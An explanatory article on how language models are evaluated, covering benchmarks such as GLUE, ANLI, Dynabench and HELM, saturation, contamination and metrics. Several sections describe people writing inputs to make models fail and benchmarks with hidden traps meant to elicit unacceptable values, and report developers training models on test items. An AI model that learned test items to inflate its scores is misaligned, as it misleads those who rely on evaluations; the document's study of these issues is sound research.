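# Adversarial and Holistic Evaluation of Language Models

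## How language models are tested and compared

Adversarial evaluation and holistic evaluation are two ways of testing language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. In adversarial evaluation, people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and update the test as models improve. In holistic evaluation, testers give every model the same wide range of tasks and report several measures for each. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with the older practice of asking every model a fixed set of questions and publishing one score.

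Such tests influence the direction of AI research as well as measuring its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech test by an American defence research agency in which AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. The result contributed to 25 years of declining interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition test called ImageNet by a wide margin, and the decline reversed.

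### A question, a score and a leaderboard

A test item might consist of the sentence "The judge called the lawyer", the question of whether it follows that the lawyer called the judge, and the stored correct answer, which is no. A benchmark is a set of such items with a rule for scoring models on them. If the rule gives a point for each right answer, model A, which answers no, scores 1, and model B, which answers yes, scores 0. The quantity that the rule measures is called a metric. Here it is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but the same item could supply other metrics, such as how long each model took or how confident it was. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores, and on this item it would place A above B.

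One item is not enough to compare the two models. Suppose the second item gives "The artist and the student called the judge" and asks whether the student called the judge. The correct answer is now yes, but A answers no again and B answers yes again, so they tie at 50%. A answers no to everything, while B answers yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Neither rule takes into account who called whom. Yet a benchmark would rank A higher if most of its items were like the first item, and B higher if most were like the second.

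Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A GSM8K score measures performance on that task, so concluding that a model can reason requires a further argument, which benchmark makers often leave out. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

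Other benchmarks can provide some evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the rest, and the scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. But benchmarks can also agree closely because they share a flaw, such as being full of items that reward word-matching.

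### Saturation and contamination

Even a valid benchmark can saturate, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* with the index exp(−R²). R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a leaderboard, divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance in the choice of items would produce. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large.

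For example, suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 items. The index is then about 0.79, which counts as high. With 10,000 items and the same scores, it would be about 0.48, or moderate, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

On this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. That count depends on the formula, which uses the square root of the number of items, where a textbook calculation would use the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. With the textbook version, the 1,000-item example drops below 0.001 and counts as hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The order therefore depends much less on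 the choice of formula than the count does. They also found that hiding the test set gave no protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Saturation is not necessarily bad, since on a valid benchmark it can simply mean that models have learned to do the task. When the top models cluster at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still score higher.

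Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, as the test intends. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text gathered from the web, and people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after release, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also describes blog posts and teaching materials that reword test problems, which a search for exact copies will miss, and developers who deliberately add test items to training data.

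Training a model on the benchmarks used to test it can raise its scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of the same small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The average score on those six benchmarks was 42.5% for the first version and 53.3% for the second. On one set of competition mathematics problems the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while on another it did not change.

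The plainest evidence from released models comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which tested four public base models (models that have had only their first, general round of training). The test gave each model some solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing after it answered. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, went on to write the test set's next questions, in order and with the right answers, although none of these were in its input. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the reference solutions and, in one case, the original's misspelling "examble".

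The researchers then rescored all four models over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This rule is harsh because it removes credit for problems the model might have solved without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to under 4, which can hardly be a fair estimate of its programming ability. But the other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points under the same rule, so the leak was very unequal, and unequal leaks distort a ranking.

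Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark without training on its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for this with 89 programming tasks, each in its original form and a slightly altered one. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. Part of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder, but small changes would not be expected to lower scores this much if the models' skill transferred fully.

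### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in April 2018, introduced the benchmark whose fate did most to prompt the newer methods. The General Language Understanding Evaluation combined nine existing English datasets. In one task a model had to tell whether a film review was favourable, in another whether two questions meant the same thing, and in several others whether one sentence followed from another. Developers typically trained their model on examples of each task and then uploaded its answers to the test items. The correct answers to some of these items had never been public. A website ranked the models on a leaderboard by their average score across the nine tasks.

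GLUE conveniently reduces performance on nine datasets to a single score. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe how it became a general marker of progress for the field, with success on its tasks taken as progress towards language understanding as a whole. That interpretation is a claim about construct validity, and nine datasets are a slender basis for it.

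Scores on the GLUE benchmark rose very fast. The early language models GPT and BERT scored 72.8 and 80.2. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best system had reached 88.4 by July 2019, compared with 87.1 for human non-experts. GLUE was then little more than a year old, and its makers had thought that the methods of the time could not solve it.

The group behind GLUE and others replaced it with SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks picked for their difficulty. The best of the initial models averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8, and the SuperGLUE team expected the gaps to be hard to close. *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper that introduced a Microsoft model of that name, reports that the model reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020, about nineteen months after SuperGLUE's release. A combination of several such models soon scored 90.3, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*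 (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean that AI had passed people on every task.

The task-by-task results justified the caution. People still beat the single DeBERTa model on five of the eight tasks, with perfect scores on two of them, one about cause and effect and one about which noun a pronoun refers to. The model led overall by a tenth of a point, but people would have stayed ahead without one reading-comprehension task, where the human score was unusually low and the model led by about nine points.

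Meanwhile, other researchers found that models with high scores still made simple mistakes. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were doing what model B does in the example above. They tested BERT and three other models trained on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's tasks on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT got 84% of the ordinary MNLI test right. They then generated thousands of plain sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The right answer was "yes" for half the pairs and "no" for the rest. The models were nearly perfect on the "yes" pairs but mostly scored under 10% on the "no" pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got none right when the second sentence merely swapped subject and object, as with the judge and the lawyer. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the whole set.

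The word-matching shortcut usually worked on the training examples where it applied. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples in which it gives the right answer and 261 in which it doesn't. When they added 30,000 new sentence pairs to the training data, built on the same patterns as their own test and split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, most of the models then did very well on that test. The failure therefore came largely from the original training data. The standard test would not have revealed it, because the test items came from the same source as the training examples and the same shortcut worked on them.

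The BERT in this experiment was a small version that had not passed the human baseline, but the systems at the top of GLUE had a similar weakness. GLUE included a separate diagnostic set covering skills such as negation and logic, which did not count towards the average. Wang and colleagues (2019) scored models at 0.42 and people at 0.80 on this set, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) concluded from many such findings, in *Dynabench*, that standard benchmarks overstate what models can do.

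### Two responses and three questions

Dynabench is a web platform for renewing a test as models improve. People write items that try to make a live model fail, and other people check that the items are fair. Once developers have trained a stronger model, people write new items against that one. This kind of benchmark is supposed to get harder as models get better and to expose shortcuts that a fixed test misses.

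*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a broader benchmark, HELM. It tests models in many scenarios, each a use of a model defined by task, domain and language, and measures qualities such as fairness and toxicity as well as accuracy. Every model gets the same prompts under the same conditions. Before HELM, developers had largely chosen their own tests. Models had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios on average, and some prominent models had no scenarios in common.

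Adversarial and holistic evaluation differ because an evaluation can measure how a model does on average, how badly it can fail, or which of two models is better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how far these measures can diverge. The team tested BERT and a successor, RoBERTa, on the GLUE task of deciding whether two questions mean the same. Average accuracy was nearly equal, at 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa. The team then wrote simple items that each tested one skill. BERT failed on every pair in which one question was about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other about their life after, while RoBERTa failed on none. But when one question asked whether someone is an adviser and the other whether that person used to be one, RoBERTa failed on 96.8% of the pairs and BERT on 61.8%.

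The two models perform equally well on average, but each does terribly on different kinds of questions. We can't tell which model is better from the accuracy figures. We could use the failure rates only if we knew how often each kind of question comes up in use, which we can't learn from test items written to expose a weakness.

A model's average score depends on the mix of test items, and it is informative only to the extent that the mix resembles how people will use the model. A worst-case result depends on how hard and how cleverly testers search for failures, so finding none may only mean that the search was weak. Kiela and colleagues still consider the worst case more interesting than the average, because systems in critical settings have to handle it. Ranking models requires less accuracy than measuring either, because the order stays correct even when all the scores are too high, as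 long as they are too high by the same amount. Most disagreements about adversarial and holistic evaluation stem from questions about averages, worst cases and rankings, and they often begin when someone uses a test built to measure one of these to draw conclusions about another.

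## The case for asking people to make models fail

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench on the view that a model's average performance matters less than how it performs against someone trying to break it. A filter for hateful posts, for example, faces people who keep rewording a post until it gets through. A fixed test doesn't change in response to the model, so a high score is weak evidence that the filter would catch posts reworded to evade it.

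A person questioning a model live is also good at exposing its shortcuts. Nie, Williams and colleagues recount in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) that in an early set of questions about images, "2" was the right answer to 39% of those that began with "how many". A model could do well on these without looking at the images. A live questioner would probably soon notice that it kept answering "2" and show it a picture of three cats. Meta AI's launch post for the Dynabench platform, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), compares this to an oral exam, where memorised facts don't help a student answer unexpected questions.

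Unlike an average score, errors found this way also don't depend on the mix of test items. If a model gets a plain sentence wrong and several people get it right, the model hasn't fully learned the task, even if such sentences are rare in practice.

The other argument is about saturation. GLUE had to be replaced, but the people running a Dynabench task can start another round once new models handle most of the items that fooled earlier ones. Meta AI claims that this process "cannot saturate", which is true only while people can still find mistakes that other people recognise as mistakes. Each finished round is still a fixed benchmark that can saturate like any other.

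### One round, step by step

The idea of writing against a live model is older than Dynabench. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) let question writers see a model's predictions while they edited. Dynabench's protocol more closely follows that of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie and colleagues collected in three rounds. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, as with the judge and the lawyer.

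A writer hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk sees a short passage (the context) and a target label. Depending on the label, the writer must produce a sentence (the hypothesis) that is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. After submitting it, the writer immediately sees the probability the target model assigns to each label. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model picks a different label, the writer explains why it may have failed.

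Two other people then check the label. If both agree with the writer, the item counts as a confirmed error. If they split, a third person breaks the tie. If both checkers agree on a different label, they can overrule the writer, and the item then goes only into the training data. The researchers discard items on which nobody agrees.

One item from the second round used a passage about melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, and ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The target label was "definitely incorrect", and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled this "definitely correct". Most of the sentence's words come from the passage, so the model may have used the same word-matching shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found. The first checker agreed with the writer, the second chose "neither", and the third agreed with the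 writer, which confirmed the model's error.

At the end of each round, Nie and colleagues set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test set and added the rest to the training data, along with the many sentences that the model had got right. They kept some writers' work out of the training data so that a model couldn't do well on those items just by learning the writers' habits. Then they trained a stronger model on everything collected so far and began again.

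| Round | Target model | Source of passages | Items | Confirmed errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, with more training data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, a GLUE task | 102,859 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

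The first target model was trained on two older inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The RoBERTa models were also trained on a fact-checking dataset and on data from the earlier rounds. From the second round on, the system picked one copy of the model at random for each try, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single model. The rate rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%.

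The resulting tests were very hard for the models of the time. The BERT model from the first round scored 91.3% on SNLI but only about 29% on the second and third rounds, even though writers had written those items to fool a different model. Guessing would give 33%. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third.

A RoBERTa model that saw only the written sentences, without the passages, scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, almost as much as the full model. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the items were too hard for the full model to use the passages. But the sentences must also have contained clues to their labels, or the score would have been close to 33%. The same test gave 71.4% on SNLI, so writing sentences to fool a model seems to have reduced such clues without removing them.

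The checks also establish only that people agree on an answer, which can still be debatable or go out of date. In one passage, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The stored answer for "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing" is "definitely incorrect", and both checkers agreed. In conversation "some" usually suggests "not all", but in logic anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. Another item includes the statement that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. Films of that name came out in 1978 and 2004, so the statement was right in 2019 and has been wrong since. Such cases may be uncommon. A linguist who reviewed 500 items from each round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

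### What the error rate counts

The second-to-last column of the table gives the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirmed divided by the number of items collected. In ANLI, the items include failed attempts. If a writer fails nine times on a passage and fools the model on the tenth try, and checkers confirm the error, that adds one error and ten items, for a rate of 10%. The writer's success rate per passage would be 100%. An error rate below 10% is therefore compatible with writers fooling the model on most passages.

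Kiela and colleagues reported much higher error rates for Dynabench's first four tasks and took them as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved.

| Task | Validated model error rate | Items | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |

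The inference task includes all three rounds of ANLI, so its 33.24% error rate looks inconsistent with ANLI's own figures. A 33.24% rate across all 170,294 items would mean about 56,600 confirmed errors. ANLI supplied 169,265 of those items but only about 16,100 confirmed errors, and the remaining 1,029 items are too few to account for the rest. The most likely explanation is that the rate covers only those 1,029 items, which belong to a fourth round that had just begun. An error count of 342 out of 1,029 gives 33.24%.

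The question-answering figure fits the same explanation. The first round of that task contributed 36,000 questions, all of which a model had answered incorrectly, so a rate over the whole set would be far above a third. The second round contributed the other 406, and 137 out of 406 is 33.74%. Kiela and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, because only about one in ten two-decimal percentages corresponds to a whole number of items out of 1,029, and about one in 25 to a whole number out of 406.

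This doesn't explain why the fourth and newest inference round had a higher rate than the third. It used different passages, from Wikipedia's featured articles, and combined two types of model as its target. Its writers may also have been more skilled, and the round was still small, so the increase isn't evidence that models had got worse.

The other two rates remain puzzling. The sentiment total of 19,975 is exactly the number of sentences in the second round of DynaSent, the dataset behind that task, but writers in that round fooled the model only about 19% of the time. The hate speech total also matches the published dataset, whose overall error rate is 36.6%. The item totals don't explain either difference. Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing rates across tasks, since the interfaces and target models differed.

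Even within one task, the rate depends on both the writers and the model. Nie and colleagues take a lower rate to mean a better model only if the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay the same. *Models in the Loop* (2021), which tested software that helps people write questions, uses the same rate to measure how effective the writers are. The rate could therefore fall because the model improved or because the writers got tired.

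### Do the items outlast the model?

If test items were hard only for the model people wrote them against, each new model would make the previous round worthless. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, examined this using reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an older model, BiDAF.

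A model's answer can be right even if its wording differs slightly from the writer's, so the model counts as beaten only if the word overlap between the two answers, measured by F1, is 40% or less. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer and the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. If the writer marks "New York" and the model picks "New York City", the shares are two thirds and one, so F1 is 80% and the model wins.

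Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. But the questions that stronger models got wrong were also harder for people. At least one of three checkers gave a matching answer to 88.0% of the questions aimed at BiDAF, compared with 82.6% of those aimed at RoBERTa. This is a problem because the method needs questions that people can answer and models can't, and there may be fewer of these as models improve.

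Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original copy had got every question in one set wrong, but the retrained copies gave exactly the right answer to an average of 19.7% of them.

Questions written to make one model fail kept much of their value for training other models. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored an average F1 of 22.1 on questions written to make it fail. After training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, it scored 39.9 on the same test, almost as high as the 41.0 it scored after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

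Questions from an old round can remain useful as training data after they have stopped being much of a challenge to new models. RoBERTa, trained on all the data together, scored 74.1 on the questions written to fool BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, it scored 52.7, while people scored 73.7.

### Unnatural text and repeated tricks

People trying to fool a model may write things nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that text from paid online workers is somewhat artificial anyway. They recommend combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, ideally from real use, so that a test covers both the average and the worst case.

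The best support for mixing comes from *Beat the AI*, although it concerns training data, not tests. RoBERTa scored 72.1 on ordinary questions after training only on questions written to make it fail, compared with 82.8 after training on the same number of ordinary ones. When Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full set of 87,599 ordinary ones, RoBERTa scored 86.5 on ordinary questions, against 86.3 without the addition, and its score on adversarial questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9. The mixture had almost nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, and Kiela and colleagues note that the result might not hold for a different balance.

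Another way to get more natural text is to give writers a real sentence to start from. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of writing for the sentiment task, in which a model labels a sentence positive, negative or neutral. Some writers started from scratch, while others received a sentence from a real customer review, known as a prompt, and could edit it until it fooled the model.

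In small trials, the edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and looked more like the naturally occurring sentences from the project's first round. Some of that resemblance was expected, because the prompts and the first-round sentences came from the same review website. The unprompted sentences had a clearer defect: many writers fooled the model in the same way, by reporting other people's opinion and rejecting it. Dozens of sentences followed this pattern, such as "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Potts and colleagues stopped using unprompted writing and excluded the sentences it had produced from the test set.

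Repeated tricks matter because a model may learn to handle one of them without getting better at the task. Kiela and colleagues worry that progress could become circular, with writers concentrating on one weakness while newer models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. They recommend keeping every old round and testing on all of them, along with any good fixed test, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They compare this to software testing, where programmers keep old tests when they add new ones.

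ANLI shows little sign of such forgetting, probably because each new model trained on all the earlier data. BERT scored 57.3% on the first round after training on two rounds and 57.2% after training on three. But researchers need a test from another source to tell whether a model has improved beyond the tricks that ANLI's writers thought of.

For their hate speech project, *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) employed 20 trained annotators over four rounds, beginning with a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing datasets. In the second round, the annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and in the last two they drew inspiration from real hateful content. About half the entries in the last three rounds were small edits of other entries that reversed the correct label, for instance by changing the target of abuse from an ethnic group to the local council.

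Vidgen and colleagues had the same problem with repetition. Some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the name of the group, partly to raise the model's error rate, until the researchers banned templates. The model also did substantially worse on text by annotators whose work was not in its training data, which suggests that it had partly learned the other annotators' habits. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not used for training.

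The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, since the annotators were also getting better at fooling the model. That may be true, but the gains also seem to have been shrinking. On the fourth round's test set, the final model scored 76.0 and the previous model 74.8, though the annotators had written those entries to fool the final model.

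The outside check was HateCheck, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). Each of its 29 tests covers either one way of expressing hate or a harmless use of similar language. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. The first target model got 60% of HateCheck right and the final one 95%, while the best system that Röttger and colleagues had tested got 77%. The second model recognised 91% of the hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model did.

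The jump to 95% is good evidence that the models learned something general from the rounds, but HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test. The two projects shared authors, and the second round's list of weaknesses covered much the same ground as HateCheck's tests. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck entries apart from capitals and punctuation, which is far too few to explain the improvement, although the similar kinds of trick may explain some of it. They also stress that passing HateCheck rules out particular weaknesses but doesn't prove that a model is good in general.

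### Scores that change between rounds

Kiela and colleagues say the main obstacle to wider use of their method is probably the difficulty of comparing results over time. Their first answer is that researchers already accept this difficulty elsewhere. The machine translation contest WMT issues new test material every year, and nobody expects a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016. This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up on measuring progress from one round to the next.

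A better answer is to run old models on new items. Developers upload their models to Dynabench, not just the models' answers, so the platform can test the models again later. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes how the platform automatically evaluates every uploaded model when a task's organisers add a new dataset. All the models then have scores on the same items, although items aimed at one model may still be unfairly hard for it.

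Adding a task used to take months of programming, but Dynatask builds the web pages and the testing system from a short settings file. By 2022 the platform had 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 items. Someone still had to find and pay the writers and checkers, which remained the main cost of the method.

### Free-form answers

A computer can mark the answers in all four of the first tasks, either by comparing two labels or, when the answer is a few words from a passage, by applying an overlap rule. Neither method works well when a model writes its own reply, because a good answer can share few words with the stored one and a bad answer can share most of them. For example, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug isn't safe in pregnancy" have an F1 of 83%. If one were the stored answer and the model gave the other, the model would win under the rule from *Beat the AI*.

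Replies that are hard to mark are a particular problem in adversarial data collection, because the writer needs to know straight away whether the model has failed. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning the task into multiple choice with tempting wrong answers, or asking the writer whether the reply is good enough. Thrush and colleagues built the second method into Dynatask. Asking the writer is flexible, but a writer who earns a bonus for fooling the model, as in *Models in the Loop*, has a reason to judge borderline replies harshly. Checkers therefore have to judge the model's reply as well as the question.

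Some recent benchmarks do more of this work in advance. For *ABench* (2026), experts in what it calls the Chinese value system wrote 2,895 open-ended questions meant to draw out unacceptable values. Each question gives the model a role, such as doctor or diplomat, and contains a hidden trap. The experts had to make the malice neither so obvious that a keyword would trigger a refusal nor so obscure that the model would misunderstand the situation. They also wrote a reference answer to every question, and the scoring criteria are based on these answers.

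The reference answer makes scoring more consistent, but it also builds in the experts' opinions. *ABench* requires each reference answer to take a firm stance and cover the relevant values, so a model that defends a different position well could lose marks. A model's score is best understood as a measure of its agreement with one set of values. With ANLI, by contrast, people could check most labels against the passage.

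*AdversaRiskQA* (2026) instead narrows what counts as a mistake. Each prompt presents a false statement as common knowledge, followed by a question that assumes it is true. In one, the false statement is that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart, and the question is who performed it. The reply can take any form, but the main check is whether it corrects the false statement. Some replies are still hard to judge because models sometimes avoid the question. Prompts about police powers or criminal liability often triggered the models' safety mechanisms, and a refusal to give legal advice neither accepts nor corrects the false statement.

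## The case for measuring many things in many settings

Adversarial data collection shows how a model fails when someone tries to trick it, but not how well it summarises the news, whether it works equally well for speakers of different dialects, or how long people wait for its answers. Liang and colleagues designed HELM to measure all of these. They regard a language model as a general-purpose tool with too many uses for one task to represent, and they expect people to disagree about which qualities matter. Speed, for example, may matter more in a phone app than elsewhere.

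"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" defines holistic evaluation as covering a broad range of scenarios, stating what is left out, and measuring several qualities in each scenario. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy and left qualities such as toxicity to separate datasets. But a model's behaviour on a set of provocative prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour when it summarises an article. Evaluators also need to measure accuracy and fairness on the same task to see whether a gain in one comes with a loss in the other.

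Finally, it standardises the conditions, because earlier results on the same dataset were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers had trained their models on examples of the task, while others had only put a few examples in the prompt.

### Choosing what to test

BIG-bench, released in the same year as HELM, also aimed for breadth, but its tasks came from volunteers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes it as a joint effort by teams at OpenAI and Google and the wider AI and software communities. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) analysed 134 of its tasks in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*. The full collection covers topics from physics and software development to childhood development and social bias. Open contribution brings in tasks that a small team would not think of, but it gives no way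 to tell what the collection is missing.

For HELM, Liang and colleagues instead began by mapping out the possible tasks, domains and languages, and they split the domain into the kind of text, who wrote it and when. One scenario might be answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English, and another might be detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt. Laying out the possibilities exposes the gaps. For instance, hardly any datasets contain text by elderly people.

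*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* drew its tasks from the subject list of ACL 2022, a large conference on language processing. It kept those that suited an English text model and that users would meet directly. This ruled out natural language inference, the task behind ANLI, because few products involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Six kinds of task remained: question answering, search, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and a mixed group of text classification tasks. These became 16 core scenarios, nine of them question answering. Another 26 scenarios each target a particular skill or risk, such as reasoning or the repetition of copyrighted text.

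The plan draws on a conference's subject list, so it favours what researchers study. The list omitted work such as copywriting, which customers were already using models for. Liang and colleagues also covered tasks, domains and varieties of English separately, not in every combination. HELM might therefore miss a model that detects toxicity well in general but poorly in text by a marginalised group.

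A long list of tasks doesn't guarantee breadth. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on past BIG-bench results to predict results withheld from it. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores when results were withheld at random, and 86% when all results for whole model families on whole tasks were withheld. Some of this success is unsurprising, because the network's inputs included each model's size and larger models tend to score higher. Still, many of the tasks must carry overlapping information. Ye and colleagues found a set of tasks one-third the size of BIG-bench Hard, a popular subset, that was just as informative about the remaining tasks.

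BIG-bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models scored above 90% on it by early 2025. The benchmark's breadth had not protected it from saturation. Some of its questions also had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, for example, three "L" commands always meant a triangle. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones that test similar skills. They borrowed from adversarial evaluation by revising each task until two of Google's models both scored below 70%.

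### How HELM tests a model

A HELM run combines a scenario, a way of adapting the model to it, and a set of metrics. One scenario uses the anatomy questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In a typical question, the model must choose whether the body's ability to maintain its normal state is called anabolism, catabolism, tolerance or homeostasis.

HELM adapts the model to the exam with a prompt instead of training it. The prompt begins with a one-line description of the task, followed by five solved questions, each with its options and the letter of the right answer. It ends with the test question, its options and the word "Answer:", and the model continues the text. Here HELM limits the continuation to one token (a word or part of a word) and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If that token is "D", for homeostasis, the answer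 is right.

The five solved questions stay the same for every test question and every model. Because the choice of examples can affect the score, the 2022 study ran each test three times with different sets of five. It used at most 1,000 test items per scenario. The software computes all the metrics from the model's outputs and their probabilities. For a scenario like this one, Liang and colleagues give an illustrative result of 57.1% accuracy, which drops to 55.1% under the robustness test and 52.4% under the fairness test.

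### Seven metrics

To choose the metrics, Liang and colleagues listed the qualities that researchers study at the main AI conferences and kept those that a tester can measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They excluded interpretability because it requires access to the model's internals, and trustworthiness because it depends on the social setting. The remaining seven were practical to measure for almost any model, but they aren't necessarily the most important.

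| Metric | What HELM measures | Core scenarios, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers, or a similar score such as word overlap | 16 |
| Calibration | How well a model's probabilities match how often it is right | 14 |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each item, for example with typos | 14 |
| Fairness | The same, with changes to dialect or to the race or gender of people in the text; also gaps in accuracy between groups, where the data identify them | 14 |
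| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions social groups or links them to stereotypes | 12 |
| Toxicity | Share of the model's outputs that a separate program, Perspective API, classes as toxic | 12 |
| Efficiency | Time per answer, and estimated energy use and carbon emissions from training | 16 |

These add up to 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Eight of the 14 missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text of its own. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarisation scenarios. Liang and colleagues doubted, for example, that altered articles would give valid robustness scores for summaries.

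Fairness concerns how accurate a model is for different groups, while bias concerns what it writes about them. Suppose a model's outputs contain five male words, such as "he" and "father", and two female ones. The shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 away from an even split, so the bias score is 0.214. The method is crude, since a story about two brothers would count as biased, but it works on any text.

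A model is well calibrated if, out of 1,000 answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 700 are right. To measure this, HELM sorts a model's answers by probability, divides them into ten groups of equal size and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average probability in group|

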